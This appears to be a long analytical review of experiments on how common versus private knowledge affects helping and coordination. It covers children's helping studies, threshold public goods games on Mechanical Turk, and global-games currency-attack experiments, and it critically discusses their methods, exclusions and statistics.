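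Strategic waiting does not explain every bystander effect. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2017) gave seven participants £10 each and matched them with one person who had nothing. In the control condition, the experimenters picked one of the seven decisions at random and carried it out, even if it was a refusal. In the bystander condition, they picked only among decisions to give, so a participant could refuse and still hope that someone else would pay. The share who gave fell from 44 percent in the control condition to 33 percent in the bystander condition, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The researchers also asked participants what they expected the others to do, and found little sign that people were leaving the cost to others or felt less responsible.

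The recipients did better with bystanders because only one of the seven had to give. If each gives with a probability of 33 percent, the chance that at least one does is 94 percent.

The merchants' game shows that people can use what others know when they decide whether to help, but it does not establish that witnesses to an accident go through the same steps. A merchant has a selfish reason to want someone to fetch the supplies, because she pays a fine if nobody does. People who give to a stranger may want to do the giving themselves, in which case somebody else's gift is no substitute. Real emergencies also leave less time for calculation, and Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) point to evidence that some forms of helping are reflexive.

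### When only one person can help

In the merchants' game, Anna considers what other possible helpers know. A helper may also care about what the person in need knows. Siposova, Grueneisen and colleagues tested this in *Common knowledge that help is needed increases helping behavior in children* with 100 six-year-olds, each alone with an adult who needed help.

The adult was an experimenter who walked with a crutch and had her other arm in a sling. Early in the session, an assistant took an object off a chair for her to show the child that she couldn't do it herself. The assistant then asked the child to keep wearing silent headphones and explained that everyone would think the child couldn't hear. For half of the children, the assistant added that the experimenter knew they could hear, and the experimenter confirmed it. For the other half, the experimenter said aloud that the child couldn't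 hear her at all.

The children then went behind a barrier to collect stickers from a box. The box's door locked permanently when they let go of it, so leaving meant giving up the remaining stickers. While the assistant was out of the room, the experimenter came back, repeated what she believed about the headphones, and found a cardboard box on her chair. Over about a minute she said, as if to herself, that she wanted to sit down but could not move the cardboard box on her own, and that her leg hurt.

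When the experimenter knew that the child could hear her, 24 of 50 children (48 percent) helped, compared with 14 of 50 (28 percent) when she thought that the child could not. Helpers took an average of 26 seconds in the first group and 34 in the second. About three in five children in each group later mentioned that she had needed help, so the second group had not simply missed what she said.

The effect is worth taking seriously, but the experiment measured it only roughly. With 50 children in each group, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. In their own analysis, which also took into account how quickly children helped, the researchers found that children in the common-knowledge group were about twice as likely to start helping at any given moment (95 percent interval: 1.09 to 4.09 times as likely).

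Excluding some children from the analysis could have enlarged the difference. The researchers left out seven further children who made their knowledge common when it was supposed to stay separate, for example by telling the experimenter that they could hear her after all. This was reasonable, because those children were no longer in the state the experiment was meant to test, but children who volunteer such information may also be more likely to help. Counting all seven as helpers raises the rate in that group from 28 to about 37 percent and shrinks the gap from 20 points to 11. This is the worst case, since some of the seven would presumably have kept collecting stickers.

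Siposova and colleagues argue that common knowledge strengthened the children's sense of obligation. They give the example of a man sitting on a crowded bus when an elderly woman with a cane gets on. He can pretend not to have noticed her if he has seen only her reflection in the window, but once they make eye contact, he can no longer plausibly deny knowing that she needs a seat. Sympathy alone cannot explain the result, because both groups of children heard the same complaints.

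The researchers acknowledge that a child might instead have helped because she feared a reproach or did not want to disappoint the experimenter. The children may also simply have been responding to a request, without thinking about whether they could deny knowing that the adult needed help. An adult who says "I can't move the box away on my own" when she knows a child can hear her is close to asking for help, but if she thinks the child can't hear her, she is only talking to herself. Common knowledge would still matter under this explanation, because it turns a complaint into a request.

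The experiment also cannot show whether common knowledge increased helping or separate knowledge reduced it. Siposova and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that there is any neutral condition to compare the two with.

### Why publicity works in both directions

The two sets of experiments compare publicity with different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether it makes people more or less helpful. The child whom the experimenter believed to be deaf knew that the experimenter needed help, and also knew that the experimenter was unaware the child had heard. This resembles the position of the second-order merchant, who knows that the others have heard but whose own knowledge is hidden from them. Helping was low in both cases and higher when the need was common knowledge. Among the merchants, publicity reduced helping only compared with private knowledge, when a merchant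 thought nobody else could help.

The reasons for the low rates differ, though. A hidden merchant expects somebody else to volunteer. A hidden child has nobody else to rely on and can expect the experimenter to go without help if she stays with her stickers, so being hidden gives her only an excuse for not helping.

A public announcement can therefore tell a possible helper that others may act in her place, but it can also let people hold her responsible if she doesn't act. Suppose that every merchant who refuses after an announcement feels embarrassment that she would pay 20 cents to avoid. Shirking is now worth 1 − *q* − 0.20, so she is indifferent when *q* is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The equilibrium rate of volunteering rises from 50 to 70 percent in pairs, and from about 16 to 26 percent in groups of five. Embarrassment makes every merchant more likely to volunteer, but each still volunteers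 less often in the larger group. A child alone with an adult has no other helper to count on, so only the pressure to help remains.

The merchants in the experiment were anonymous people online, so they probably felt little embarrassment. Colleagues in an office would feel more. According to Jarrett, Thomas and his co-authors suggest that people who ask for help by email could use the "cc" and "bcc" fields to control who knows that others have received the request. If five people each believe they are the only recipient, each should feel that the job is theirs, but all five may then do it. In the merchants' game, that would cost them $2.50 in total, when one of them could have done the job for 50 cents. The theory suggests that making the request in public and naming one person would avoid this duplication. Everyone would then know whose job it is, and the person named would have no excuse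 to wait for someone else to do it.

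## Group contributions with a threshold, and coordination in children

Many joint efforts need more than one contributor but not everyone, which places them between the case of the butcher and the baker, who both have to act, and that of the merchants, who need only one volunteer. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) gives the example of Amazonian groups who catch fish by poisoning a stream with a plant extract. Some people build a dam, some prepare and spread the poison, and others herd or spear the fish, but the work is wasted if too few turn up.

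Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of problem in *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*. They ran three preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 5,580 participants in groups of six. Each participant received $0.30 and either kept it or gave all of it to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six members, whether or not they had given. Most conditions set a minimum of two, four or six givers, and if fewer gave, the givers lost their money.

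### What giving earns

Every $0.30 in the pot becomes $0.60, which is $0.10 for each member. A giver therefore gets back only a third of her own contribution. She also gets a share of the others' contributions, but she would get that share without giving, provided the group reached the threshold. The table shows how many cents a player gains or loses by giving instead of keeping her money.

| Others who give | No threshold | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 6 |
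|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 1 | −20 | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| 2 | −20 | −20 | −30 | −30 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +10 | −30 |
| 4 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −30 |
| 5 | −20 | −20 | −20 | +30 |

With a threshold of six, the game is a stag hunt. Everyone earns $0.60 if all six give, and a player who keeps her money is sure of $0.30. Giving earns her more on average if the chance that all five others will give is above 50 percent. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 87 percent likely to give.

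With a threshold of four, giving pays only if exactly three others give. The group has an equilibrium in which four members give and two keep their money, but the keepers earn $0.70 each and the givers only $0.40. Everyone would rather be a keeper, and an announcement that four are needed doesn't indicate which four should give. Unlike the merchants, the players can't solve the problem by all giving with the same probability. For giving to pay on average, the chance that exactly three of the five others give would have to be at least 67 percent, but no shared probability of giving raises it above 35 percent.

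With a threshold of two, players have no selfish reason to give, because even a player whose contribution meets the threshold gets back only $0.20 of her $0.30. The game is therefore still a social dilemma, in which individual and group interests conflict. Deutchman writes that a threshold turns a social dilemma into a problem of coordination or anti-coordination. With these payoffs, that is true for thresholds of four and six, but not two.

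### How many gave

The participants' information about the threshold differed between conditions.

- Common knowledge: everyone in the group saw the same instructions, and everyone knew this.
- Private knowledge: the participant knew the threshold but could not be certain that the others had seen the same instructions.
- Common ignorance: everyone knew that there was a threshold, and that nobody in the group knew its size.

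The first two experiments also had a baseline condition without a threshold. The table shows the percentage of participants who contributed. Where there are two figures, the first is for common knowledge and the second for private knowledge.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2 | 78 / 70 | – | – |
| Threshold of 4 | 72 / 72 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 77 |
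| Threshold of 6 | 78 / 65 | 81 / 76 | 85 / 79 |
| All known thresholds | 76 / 69 | 80 / 74 | 83 / 78 |
| Threshold of unknown size | 73 | – | 77 |
| No threshold | 50 | 66 | – |

Common knowledge raised giving by a small but statistically significant amount each time. The overall increase was five to seven percentage points, which raised the odds of giving (the number of givers for every person who kept the money) by between 40 and 50 percent.

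This effect is far smaller than the one in the market game, where about 15 percent of participants took the risk under private knowledge and about 85 percent did after the loudspeaker announcement. Rates under common knowledge are similar in the two games, so the difference comes almost entirely from the private condition. A butcher who hasn't heard the price has no reason to make hot dogs, but a group member who hasn't heard about the threshold may well give anyway, as half to two thirds of participants did when there was no threshold. Doubt about what the others know is therefore less of a reason to hold back in the threshold game.

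Deutchman suggests that giving was already too high overall to increase much. This probably reduced the effect, but common knowledge persuaded only about a quarter of those who would otherwise have kept their money, so giving could still have risen further. Deutchman also mentions the small stakes and the weakness of on-screen instructions compared with, for example, eye contact.

Across the three experiments, the researchers excluded 36 percent of the people they recruited. In the first, they recruited 3,365 participants and analysed 2,252. Of the rest, 618 failed questions about the rules, 475 did not finish, and 20 admitted to answering three or more questions without reading them carefully. Some of the questions came after participants had read the instructions for their own condition, so the exclusions could have left different kinds of people in each condition. Deutchman reports similar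 exclusion rates across conditions, which makes this less likely. But the effect is five to seven points, so even a modest difference between the groups would matter.

### Is it coordination?

The evidence is clearest at the threshold of six, where giving was more frequent under common knowledge in all three experiments. The difference was 13 percentage points in the first experiment and five and six points in the other two, where neither difference was significant on its own. A rough pooling of the three estimates suggests that common knowledge multiplied the odds of giving by about 1.6, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

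Even under common knowledge, participants were more generous or more optimistic than the payoffs justified. If each of the others gave at the rate observed in that condition, giving returned an average of 17, 21 and 27 cents in the three experiments, compared with 30 cents for keeping the money. Under private knowledge, the expected return from giving was considerably lower, yet between 65 and 79 percent gave. Common knowledge moved a minority of players in the direction that the stag hunt predicts, but the stag hunt leaves a lot of the giving unexplained.

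The same pooling gives a multiplier of about 1.3 for the threshold of four. The first experiment found no effect at four and a significantly larger effect at six, but neither later experiment repeated that difference. More people gave under common knowledge, although groups already had more givers than they needed most of the time. If common knowledge had helped players coordinate on the equilibrium with four givers, some would have learned to let the others give. At the rates of giving observed under common knowledge, giving cost a player 13 to 15 cents on average.

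With a threshold of two, giving rose from 70 to 78 percent. This is not really coordination, because giving is unprofitable whatever a person believes about the others. The increase may still reflect confidence in others. Someone who is happy to give when others do, but would hate to be the only one, faces something like a stag hunt, even though the monetary payoffs are not those of a stag hunt. A public threshold could reassure such a person. However, only the first experiment used this threshold, and the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.033).

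The results also seem to conflict, as Deutchman notes, with the merchants' game, in which people were less willing to help after a public announcement than under private knowledge. The payoffs explain much of this difference. A merchant with private knowledge knows that nobody else will fetch the supplies, so she has a strong reason to go. A group member with private knowledge of a threshold of four can't meet it alone, but she can contribute with less risk of wasting her money once she learns that the others know about it too.

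### "Only you know for certain"

In the private condition, participants read that "only you know for certain" how many people had to give. They therefore learned that the other people were uncertain, instead of simply getting no information about what the others knew. They could easily have concluded that nobody had told the others about the threshold at all. The common-knowledge instructions assured participants that the others did know. Because the experiments compared a message that creates doubt with one that removes it, some of the difference between the conditions may come from the private message discouraging people.

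A neutral version would state the threshold without mentioning what the others know. Participants might then assume, as people in experiments usually do, that everyone had read the same page, and give as often as they did under common knowledge.

The common-ignorance condition gives some indirect evidence about whether the private wording had an effect of its own. Participants in this condition were not told that they alone had the information, and everyone knew that the others were in the same position. In the third experiment, 77 percent of them gave, almost the same as under private knowledge and significantly fewer than under common knowledge. In a new condition where nobody knew whether there was a threshold at all, 75 percent gave. Uncertainty about the threshold itself seems to discourage giving about as much as uncertainty about the others' information. That would be surprising if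 the private wording had an unusually strong effect, though it does not rule out a smaller one.

None of the three experiments tested shared knowledge, so the results cannot show whether common knowledge adds anything to the assurance that everyone has read the rules. Deutchman suggests this comparison for future work.

### Expectations and certainty

To find out why common knowledge increased giving, the researchers asked participants to predict how many of the other five would give. In the second and third experiments, they also paid $0.10 for a correct prediction and asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how certain they were of their prediction.

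Under common knowledge, participants expected about 0.3 more givers among the other five and were nine or ten points more certain. The researchers used mediation analysis to see whether these beliefs could account for the extra giving. This method splits the effect of the instructions into a part that runs through participants' beliefs and a part that remains when beliefs are held constant. About 70 to 85 percent of the effect ran through the predicted number of givers. In a separate analysis, somewhat more than half ran through certainty. The two shares overlap, because people who expected more givers may also have felt more certain. The remaining effect was not statistically significant. Deutchman and colleagues conclude that common knowledge works by reducing uncertainty about what others will do.

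This account is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it, because the experiments randomly assigned participants' instructions, not their expectations of others. Someone who has already decided to give may predict that others will give because she assumes they are like her. A trusting person may both give and expect others to give, without either causing the other. In the first experiment, everyone predicted after deciding, which made it more likely that decisions influenced predictions. In the later experiments, half of the participants predicted first, and the order made no difference. This is evidence against people simply adjusting their predictions to fit an answer they had already submitted, although a participant can settle on a choice before reporting it.

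The payoffs are a further reason for caution. In the first experiment, a participant's odds of giving rose by a factor of 3.7 with each additional giver she expected. This makes sense with a threshold of six. But with a threshold of four, a player who expects four or five others to give should keep her money, and with a threshold of two, her expectations should make no difference. A strong link across all thresholds fits better with people wanting to do what others do, or thinking that others will do what they do. Participants also expected more givers when the threshold was higher but were no more likely to give themselves, so a change in expectations did not always bring a change in behaviour.

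Certainty should encourage giving only when a player expects others to give, but the mediation analysis used the certainty rating alone. A player who is very certain that nobody will give has good reason to keep her money. The private instructions also contained the words "for certain", which may have affected how participants answered a question about certainty soon afterwards.

A better test would change expectations directly. An experimenter could truthfully tell some participants that most members of certain earlier groups had given, and tell others that few members of different groups had. All participants would have the same knowledge of the threshold. If expectations explain the effect, the first message should increase giving, and common knowledge should add little once participants have good information about how others behave.

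### An open park

The second study in Deutchman's dissertation, published as *Children Use Common Knowledge to Solve Coordination Problems* (Deutchman and McAuliffe, 2023), did include a form of shared knowledge. The participants were 133 American children aged six to nine, tested over Zoom. The researchers had recruited 151 children but excluded 18, eight of them for repeatedly failing questions about the story.

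Each child chose a cartoon character to represent her and heard three stories about a friend. She could stay at home and have a little fun alone, or go to the park, which would be the most fun if the friend came too and no fun if he didn't. The park was sometimes closed, but in every story it was open that day and the child knew it.

In one story, a messenger announced this over a loudspeaker. In another, the messenger told the child and mentioned stopping at the friend's house to tell him too. The child then had second-order knowledge: she knew that her friend knew about the park, but he did not know whether she did. In the third, the messenger told the child and did not mention the friend. Every child heard all three versions in random order. She then chose whether to go, predicted what her friend would do, and rated from 1 to 5 how sure she was and how surprised she would be if he stayed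 at home.

Children were most willing to go after the loudspeaker announcement, less willing with second-order knowledge and least willing with private knowledge. Compared with the announcement, the odds of going were about a third as high with second-order knowledge (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.80) and about 7 percent as high with private knowledge. A child who would go 90 percent of the time after the announcement would therefore go about 74 percent of the time with second-order knowledge and about 39 percent of the time with private knowledge. The children's predictions about the friend and their certainty followed the same order.

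The fall from common to second-order knowledge is interesting because the friend knows that the park is open in both stories. The children also thought he was less likely to go when he did not know that they had heard. At least some of them must have considered the situation from his side, a step that half of the adults with second-order knowledge in the market game seem to have missed or ignored.

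Before deciding, each child had to answer three questions about who knew what, with up to three attempts at each, and this may have helped them decide. The questions make it more likely that the children understood the stories, but they also pointed the children to the facts that the experimenters expected to matter. Hearing all three versions would also have drawn attention to the differences between them. The loudspeaker and the messenger differ here in the same ways as in the adult experiments, so a child might have gone to the park because an announcement sounds like an invitation.

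Nobody paid the children or gave them any real fun, and the friend was fictional. Deutchman replies that the incentives were the same in every story, so they cannot explain the differences between the stories. This answers part of the objection, but leaves open whether a child would take the same risk with something real to lose.

The researchers predicted that the effect would grow with age but found no sign that it did. They conclude that children can use common knowledge to coordinate by the age of six. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only 63 of the children were six or seven and the estimates of how the effect changes with age are very imprecise. The study could have missed a moderate improvement between six and nine. The researchers had also planned a mediation analysis like the one for adults but found it unsuitable for the data, partly because nearly all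 the children were very certain after the announcement. The children's results are therefore consistent with the idea that common knowledge reduces uncertainty, but they do not test it.

### Reasoning about a partner's mistake

Children of this age can also coordinate when common knowledge is missing, if they can work out what a partner wrongly believes. In *I Know You Don't Know I Know*, Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) tested 104 six-year-olds in pairs in Leipzig. Each of four boxes contained gummy bears and released them only if both children put a ball into it. According to the pictures on the boxes, one box held four gummy bears and the others two each. The children could not talk to each other or see each other's choice.

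While the second child was out of the room, the experimenter told the first that he had mixed up the pictures and showed her which box really held four gummy bears. Her partner would presumably still go by the pictures, so her safest choice was the box wrongly marked with four. But the second child was watching on a monitor outside. He knew where the four gummy bears were, that the first child knew this too, and that she didn't know he was watching. He could therefore expect her to choose the wrongly marked box because she thought he would, so he should choose it too.

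About 56 percent of the first children chose the marked box, compared with 8 percent in a control condition where each child had two balls and didn't need a partner. Among the second children, whose task required an extra layer of reasoning, the figures were 46 and 19 percent. Children who chose the marked box when they needed a partner often mentioned the partner when explaining their choice, while most of the others mentioned the sweets.

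An adult gave the second children nearly the whole argument, so they only had to act on it. The adult pointed out that the first child did not know they had been watching and would probably choose the box she thought they would choose.

On the other hand, the half who chose a different box may still have understood. Grueneisen and colleagues suggest that some were gambling on the larger prize. If nearly all the first children who avoided the marked box chose the one with four gummy bears, then about 44 percent of all first children chose it. A second child who also chose that box could expect about 1.8 gummy bears for the pair (0.44 × 4), compared with about 1.1 from the marked box.

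Goldvicht-Bacon and Diesendruck (2016), in *Children's capacity to use cultural focal points in coordination problems*, found that younger children, aged five, also adjusted their choices to what their partners were likely to know. The children in the park stories may therefore have thought only one or two steps ahead. A child needs only to think "he doesn't know that I know, so he might stay at home" to see why second-order knowledge is riskier than an announcement. A third-order story would have been useful because it would remove that worry without creating common knowledge.

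### A look instead of an announcement

Two other studies used eye contact instead of a loudspeaker, and offered real prizes. In Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game*, four-year-olds played with an adult. Each player could collect a plain sticker alone or try for a better prize, which they got only if both tried for it. When the better prize appeared, the adult either only looked at it or also made eye contact with the child and smiled. On the first test round, 19 of 23 children tried for the better prize after the eye contact and smile, compared with 11 of 23 when the adult only looked at the prize. The child could see the adult looking at the prize in both conditions, so doubt about whether the adult had noticed it cannot alone explain the difference. But the smile might have encouraged children to join in simply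 because it was friendly.

In *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter (2018) had 72 five-year-olds play for small individual prizes or a large joint one with a puppet. A small screen left the children unsure whether their partner could see the large prize. In both conditions, the puppet's handler made eye contact with the child while the child decided. Her look was expressive in one condition, with wide eyes and raised eyebrows, and neutral in the other. After the expressive look, 78 percent of the children tried for the large prize, compared with 47 percent after the neutral one. The researchers excluded a further 44 children, 13 of them because they gave away their decision and ten because of mistakes by the experimenter.

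Mutual gaze alone was evidently not enough, since children in both groups had it. The expressive look could have shown the child that her partner had seen the prize, which is much simpler than common knowledge. It could also have meant "let's do it". Siposova and colleagues acknowledge that their first experiment can't easily separate knowledge of the prize from an intention to go for it.

In their second experiment, both players always knew that the prize was available, and the partner, now an adult, again let the child down. The analysis covered 72 children aged six and seven who had chosen to cooperate. After an expressive look, 47 percent protested that the partner had not done what she had communicated, compared with 17 percent after a neutral look. The training had encouraged children to correct the partner when she broke her word, which probably made protest more common in both groups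 but does not explain the difference between them. Many of these children took the look as a kind of promise. One child in the first experiment had already done so, imitating the raised eyebrows and telling the puppet, "For sure you picked the wrong hole."

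## Investment and currency-attack games with public or private signals

Economists have studied publicity with coordination games played for money. In a typical experiment, students sit at separate computers, and the best choice depends on a number that the computer draws afresh each round. The experimenters either show everyone that number (a public signal) or show each player a separate number close to it (a private signal). Players face real partners for dozens of rounds and see after each one whether joint action succeeded. They can therefore change their minds if they misread the rules or misjudged the others, unlike participants who make a single decision about a butcher or a friend.

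### The currency-attack game

In the best-known game of this kind, a central bank has promised to keep its currency at a fixed exchange rate. A trader who expects the bank to break the promise can borrow the currency, sell it at the fixed rate and buy it back for less after the devaluation. She pays for the loan whether or not the bank devalues. One trader's sales make little difference, but if enough traders sell together, holding the rate becomes too expensive and the bank lets the currency fall. Economists call this collective selling a speculative attack.

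The number of sellers needed to force a devaluation depends on the state of the economy. When it is bad enough, the central bank has to devalue even if nobody attacks, so attacking is profitable whatever the others do. When it is good enough, an attack either cannot succeed or brings in less than it costs. Between these extremes, attacking is profitable only if enough others attack too, so a trader who expects them to attack has an incentive to join them. Maurice Obstfeld described currency crises this way in 1996. Bank runs and investments that need several backers have much the same structure.

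### Why private signals should leave one equilibrium

In a two-player example, Anna and Ben each decide whether to invest. The numbers come from an experiment in Szkup and Trevino (2020), *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. Staying out pays nothing, and investing costs 18. If both invest, each receives *θ*, a number that represents the state of the economy. If only one invests, that player gets nothing back unless *θ* is at least 100, in which case the project succeeds without a partner.

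Suppose that *θ* is common knowledge. If *θ* is below 18, investing loses money even if both players invest, and if it is 100 or more, investing pays even for a player who invests alone. Between these values, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. Adding 18 to every payoff gives a stag hunt with a safe payment of 18 and a joint payoff of *θ*, so Anna should invest if she thinks the chance that Ben will invest is above 18/*θ*. She cannot work out that chance from *θ* alone. One pair could invest at 30 while another stays out at 90, and a pair could switch between investing and staying out for no visible reason.

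Now suppose that Anna and Ben each see only their own number, which is within 1 of *θ*, and that beforehand all values of *θ* were about equally likely. Anna sees 50. She knows that *θ* is at least 49 and that Ben's number is at least 48, so he must know that *θ* is at least 47. She can be sure that he knows that she knows it is at least 45. Each further layer lowers the guaranteed minimum by 2, and at the seventeenth it is 17, too low for investing to pay. Both players know that they would profit by investing together, but this is no longer common knowledge.

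A player whose number is below 18 stays out, since she expects to lose money even if her partner invests. A player whose number is exactly 18 thinks her partner's is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so she gives him at most an even chance of investing. That is not enough to cover the cost, so she stays out too. A player with a slightly higher number must then allow for a partner who stays out at 18, and the same reasoning applies to her. Repeating this argument raises the threshold below which nobody invests until an even chance that the partner invests just covers the cost, which happens when *θ*/2 = 18, or *θ* = 36.

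A second chain of reasoning starts from the highest numbers. A player with a number well above 100 is certain to invest, so a player just below that region has about an even chance of a partner. Half of nearly 100 is far more than 18, so that player invests too. Repeating this argument lowers the threshold for investing until it also reaches 36. Players who follow both chains invest above roughly 36 and stay out below it, and this is the only equilibrium.

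Carlsson and van Damme published the argument in 1993 and called games of this type global games. Morris and Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998. The argument requires private signals that are precise compared with what players knew beforehand. It predicts that groups with private signals should all use the same cut-off, while groups that see the state could settle on almost any cut-off. Economists value the single equilibrium because it lets them connect a model to data. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses it to build a statistical model of coups. Some also warn, based on the theory, that a central bank that publishes too much could make crises harder to foresee.

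### Fifteen players and a hurdle

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared public and private signals with groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002), covers 13 sessions in which everybody saw the state and 12 with private signals. Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, list 29 sessions because they add four with higher stakes or more rounds.

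An experimenter read the instructions aloud, and they mentioned neither currencies nor attacks. Fifteen students each chose between two options, A and B. Option A paid 20 or 50 points for certain. Option B, which represented the attack, paid points equal to the state if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. The state was a number between 10 and 90, and a higher number meant a weaker economy. In most sessions, B paid only if all 15 students chose it at a state of 20, at least ten at 40 and at least five at 60, while one was enough from 76 upwards. Four sessions required fewer students. Private signals differed from the state by up to 10 points. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and the payment for A changed halfway through.

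Students in both conditions soon adopted cut-offs, choosing A when their number was low and B when it was high. The table shows Heinemann and colleagues' estimates of the average cut-offs in the last four rounds with each safe payment. It also shows the cut-off that would earn a group the most if everyone saw the state, and the one the theory predicts for private signals.

| Safe payment and hurdle | Most profitable | Predicted for private signals | Observed, state public | Observed, private signals |
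|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, lower hurdle | 20 | 32.4 | 26.3 | 29.8 |
| 20, higher hurdle | 20 | 41.8 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| 50, lower hurdle | 50 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.2 |
| 50, higher hurdle | 50 | 66.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 |

In every row, students who could see the state attacked at lower numbers, closer to the most profitable cut-off. The effect is small. Heinemann estimates it at 3.6 points after controlling for other differences between sessions, and the state falls within a gap of that size in fewer than one draw in twenty. Public information also lowered the state at which attacks began to succeed, by about 2.5 points. The order of play had a larger effect. Groups that began with the safe payment of 50 later set a cut-off about five points lower for the payment of 20 than groups that began with 20.

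This result differs sharply from the market game, where a loudspeaker raised joint work by 35 percentage points or more over shared knowledge. Part of the difference arises because the average includes easy decisions, such as when the number is 15 or 85, where publicity makes no difference. Publicity matters more close to the cut-off. With a safe payment of 20 and the higher hurdle, the average estimates imply that about 62 percent of students would attack at a public state of 40, compared with about 41 percent at a private signal of 40.

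In the attack game, a player with a private signal also knows much more about what the others know than a player told something by a messenger who speaks only to her. A student with a signal of 50 knows that all the others have received a signal, that the state is at least 40, and that every other player knows it is at least 20. Comparing public with private signals in this game is therefore closer to comparing common with shared knowledge, though the knowledge is imprecise.

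With private signals, the theory predicted fairly well when the safe payment was 20 but badly when it was 50, where students began attacking six to nine points below the predicted cut-off. The gap remained even with more practice, as the cut-offs in two longer sessions of 40 rounds were about 56 and 60, compared with the predicted 66. Heinemann points out that everyone profits from this mistake, so experience gives them little reason to correct it.

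The stakes may also matter. Heinemann lists one high-stakes session with private signals and one with a public state, in which a point was worth a euro in the decisions selected for payment. Students were more cautious than usual in both. With a safe payment of 20, the cut-offs were about 57 with private signals and 47 when the state was public. That gap is more than twice the usual one, but the two sessions also introduced the safe payments in opposite orders, which could account for around half of it.

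### Whether publicity made attacks less predictable

With the safe payment of 20 and the higher hurdle, the theory permits any cut-off from 20 to 76 when the state is public, but groups ended up much closer together than that. In the nine groups of newcomers that played this version, attacks began to succeed at states between about 33 and 48. The range was similar, from about 38 to 50, in the ten groups with private signals, for which the theory permits only one cut-off. Over all the standard sessions, features such as the safe payment and the hurdle explained 87 percent of the variation in average cut-offs in each condition.

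Within a group, outcomes were easier to predict when the state was public. In 24 of 26 cases with a public state, Heinemann and colleagues found no overlap between the states at which attacks failed and those at which they succeeded, compared with 9 of 24 cases with private signals. Most of this advantage comes from avoiding the errors in private signals, which can be up to 10 points off and so scatter the choices of 15 people even if they all use the same cut-off. The researchers calculated that a player in such a group would regret 0.6 or 0.7 of her ten decisions per round once she saw the outcome, while the students in the experiment regretted about one.

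The 2002 version therefore describes attacks as slightly more predictable with public information, while the 2004 article describes them as about equally predictable with public and private information. Neither finds any sign of the feared instability. This is good evidence that people can coordinate on one of many equilibria even when theory doesn't single one out, at least when "choose B if the number is high enough" is a natural rule to follow.

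The experiment is weaker evidence about real markets, where the worry is that traders will all suddenly change their minds, perhaps because of a rumour or a speech. The students saw only a stream of numbers that determined their payoffs. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) found in *The Power of Sunspots* that a public signal can trigger such a shift even when it carries no information about payoffs.

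### Learning to play safe

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) tested the theory in a simpler setting. Students in Barcelona played in pairs, changing partners over 50 rounds. The safe option paid 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 points. The joint option paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. In some sessions, both players saw the safe payment. In others, each saw one of five letters, which narrowed the payment down to two or three neighbouring values.

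With letters, a player needs only four steps of reasoning to find the single equilibrium. Someone whose letter indicates the highest payments should play safe. A player with the next letter may be facing such a partner, so she should play safe too. The same reasoning applies to each letter down the list, so nobody tries the joint option.

When both players could see that the safe payment was 50, they chose the joint option 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent with the letter that pointed to the lowest payments. This 29-point gap is far closer to the loudspeaker effect than any difference in the averages from the currency-attack game. Cabrales and colleagues found no significant difference in the first five rounds, but by the end joint play with that letter had dropped to about 12 percent. The students' comments showed no sign of the four-step argument. They seem to have given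 up on the joint option after trying it and earning nothing.

Some of the gap may have little to do with common knowledge. The letter for the lowest payments could mean 50 or 60, and given the probabilities in the design, the expected safe payment was 54. A player also had only a 43 percent chance of meeting a partner with the same letter. Playing safe was therefore somewhat more attractive than when both players saw a payment of 50, even before they considered each other's beliefs.

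A second version of the game casts more doubt on the theory. It required the same confidence in a partner, but a player who wrongly tried for the joint payoff lost 20 points in the most favourable case instead of 50. Publicity made no difference in this version. Students chose the joint option 71 percent of the time when they saw the payoffs and 73 percent of the time with the corresponding letter. In theory, private signals left only one equilibrium, but of the eight groups with letters, four ended up playing safe, two always chose the joint option and two remained divided.

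### When private signals become almost exact

A private signal with a tiny error removes common knowledge while leaving players nearly as well informed as before. Szkup and Trevino used this fact in their two-player investment game at New York University. Students kept the same partner for 50 rounds. One group saw *θ* exactly, and the others received signals whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 20. The table gives the predicted cut-offs and those estimated from the last 25 rounds.

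| Typical error of the signal | Students | Predicted cut-off | Observed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | anywhere from 18 to 100 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 38 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 44 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

The predictions fall as the signals get worse because a player with a poor signal should rely on what she knew beforehand, which in this experiment was that *θ* averaged 50, well above the cost of investing. The students did almost the reverse and were more cautious when signals were vague than when they were precise. More than three quarters of those who saw *θ* invested whenever it was above 18, the most profitable rule available.

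The theory implies that the cut-off changes sharply when even a small error replaces exact information, and that it approaches 36 as the errors shrink. No such break appeared. The cut-off rose by 18 points between exact information and an error of 10, and about two thirds of that rise came between errors of 1 and 10. The rest came between exact information and an error of 1, where common knowledge disappears but almost nothing else changes. This smaller difference is uncertain, since it is only about one and a half standard errors even if each student counts as an independent observation.

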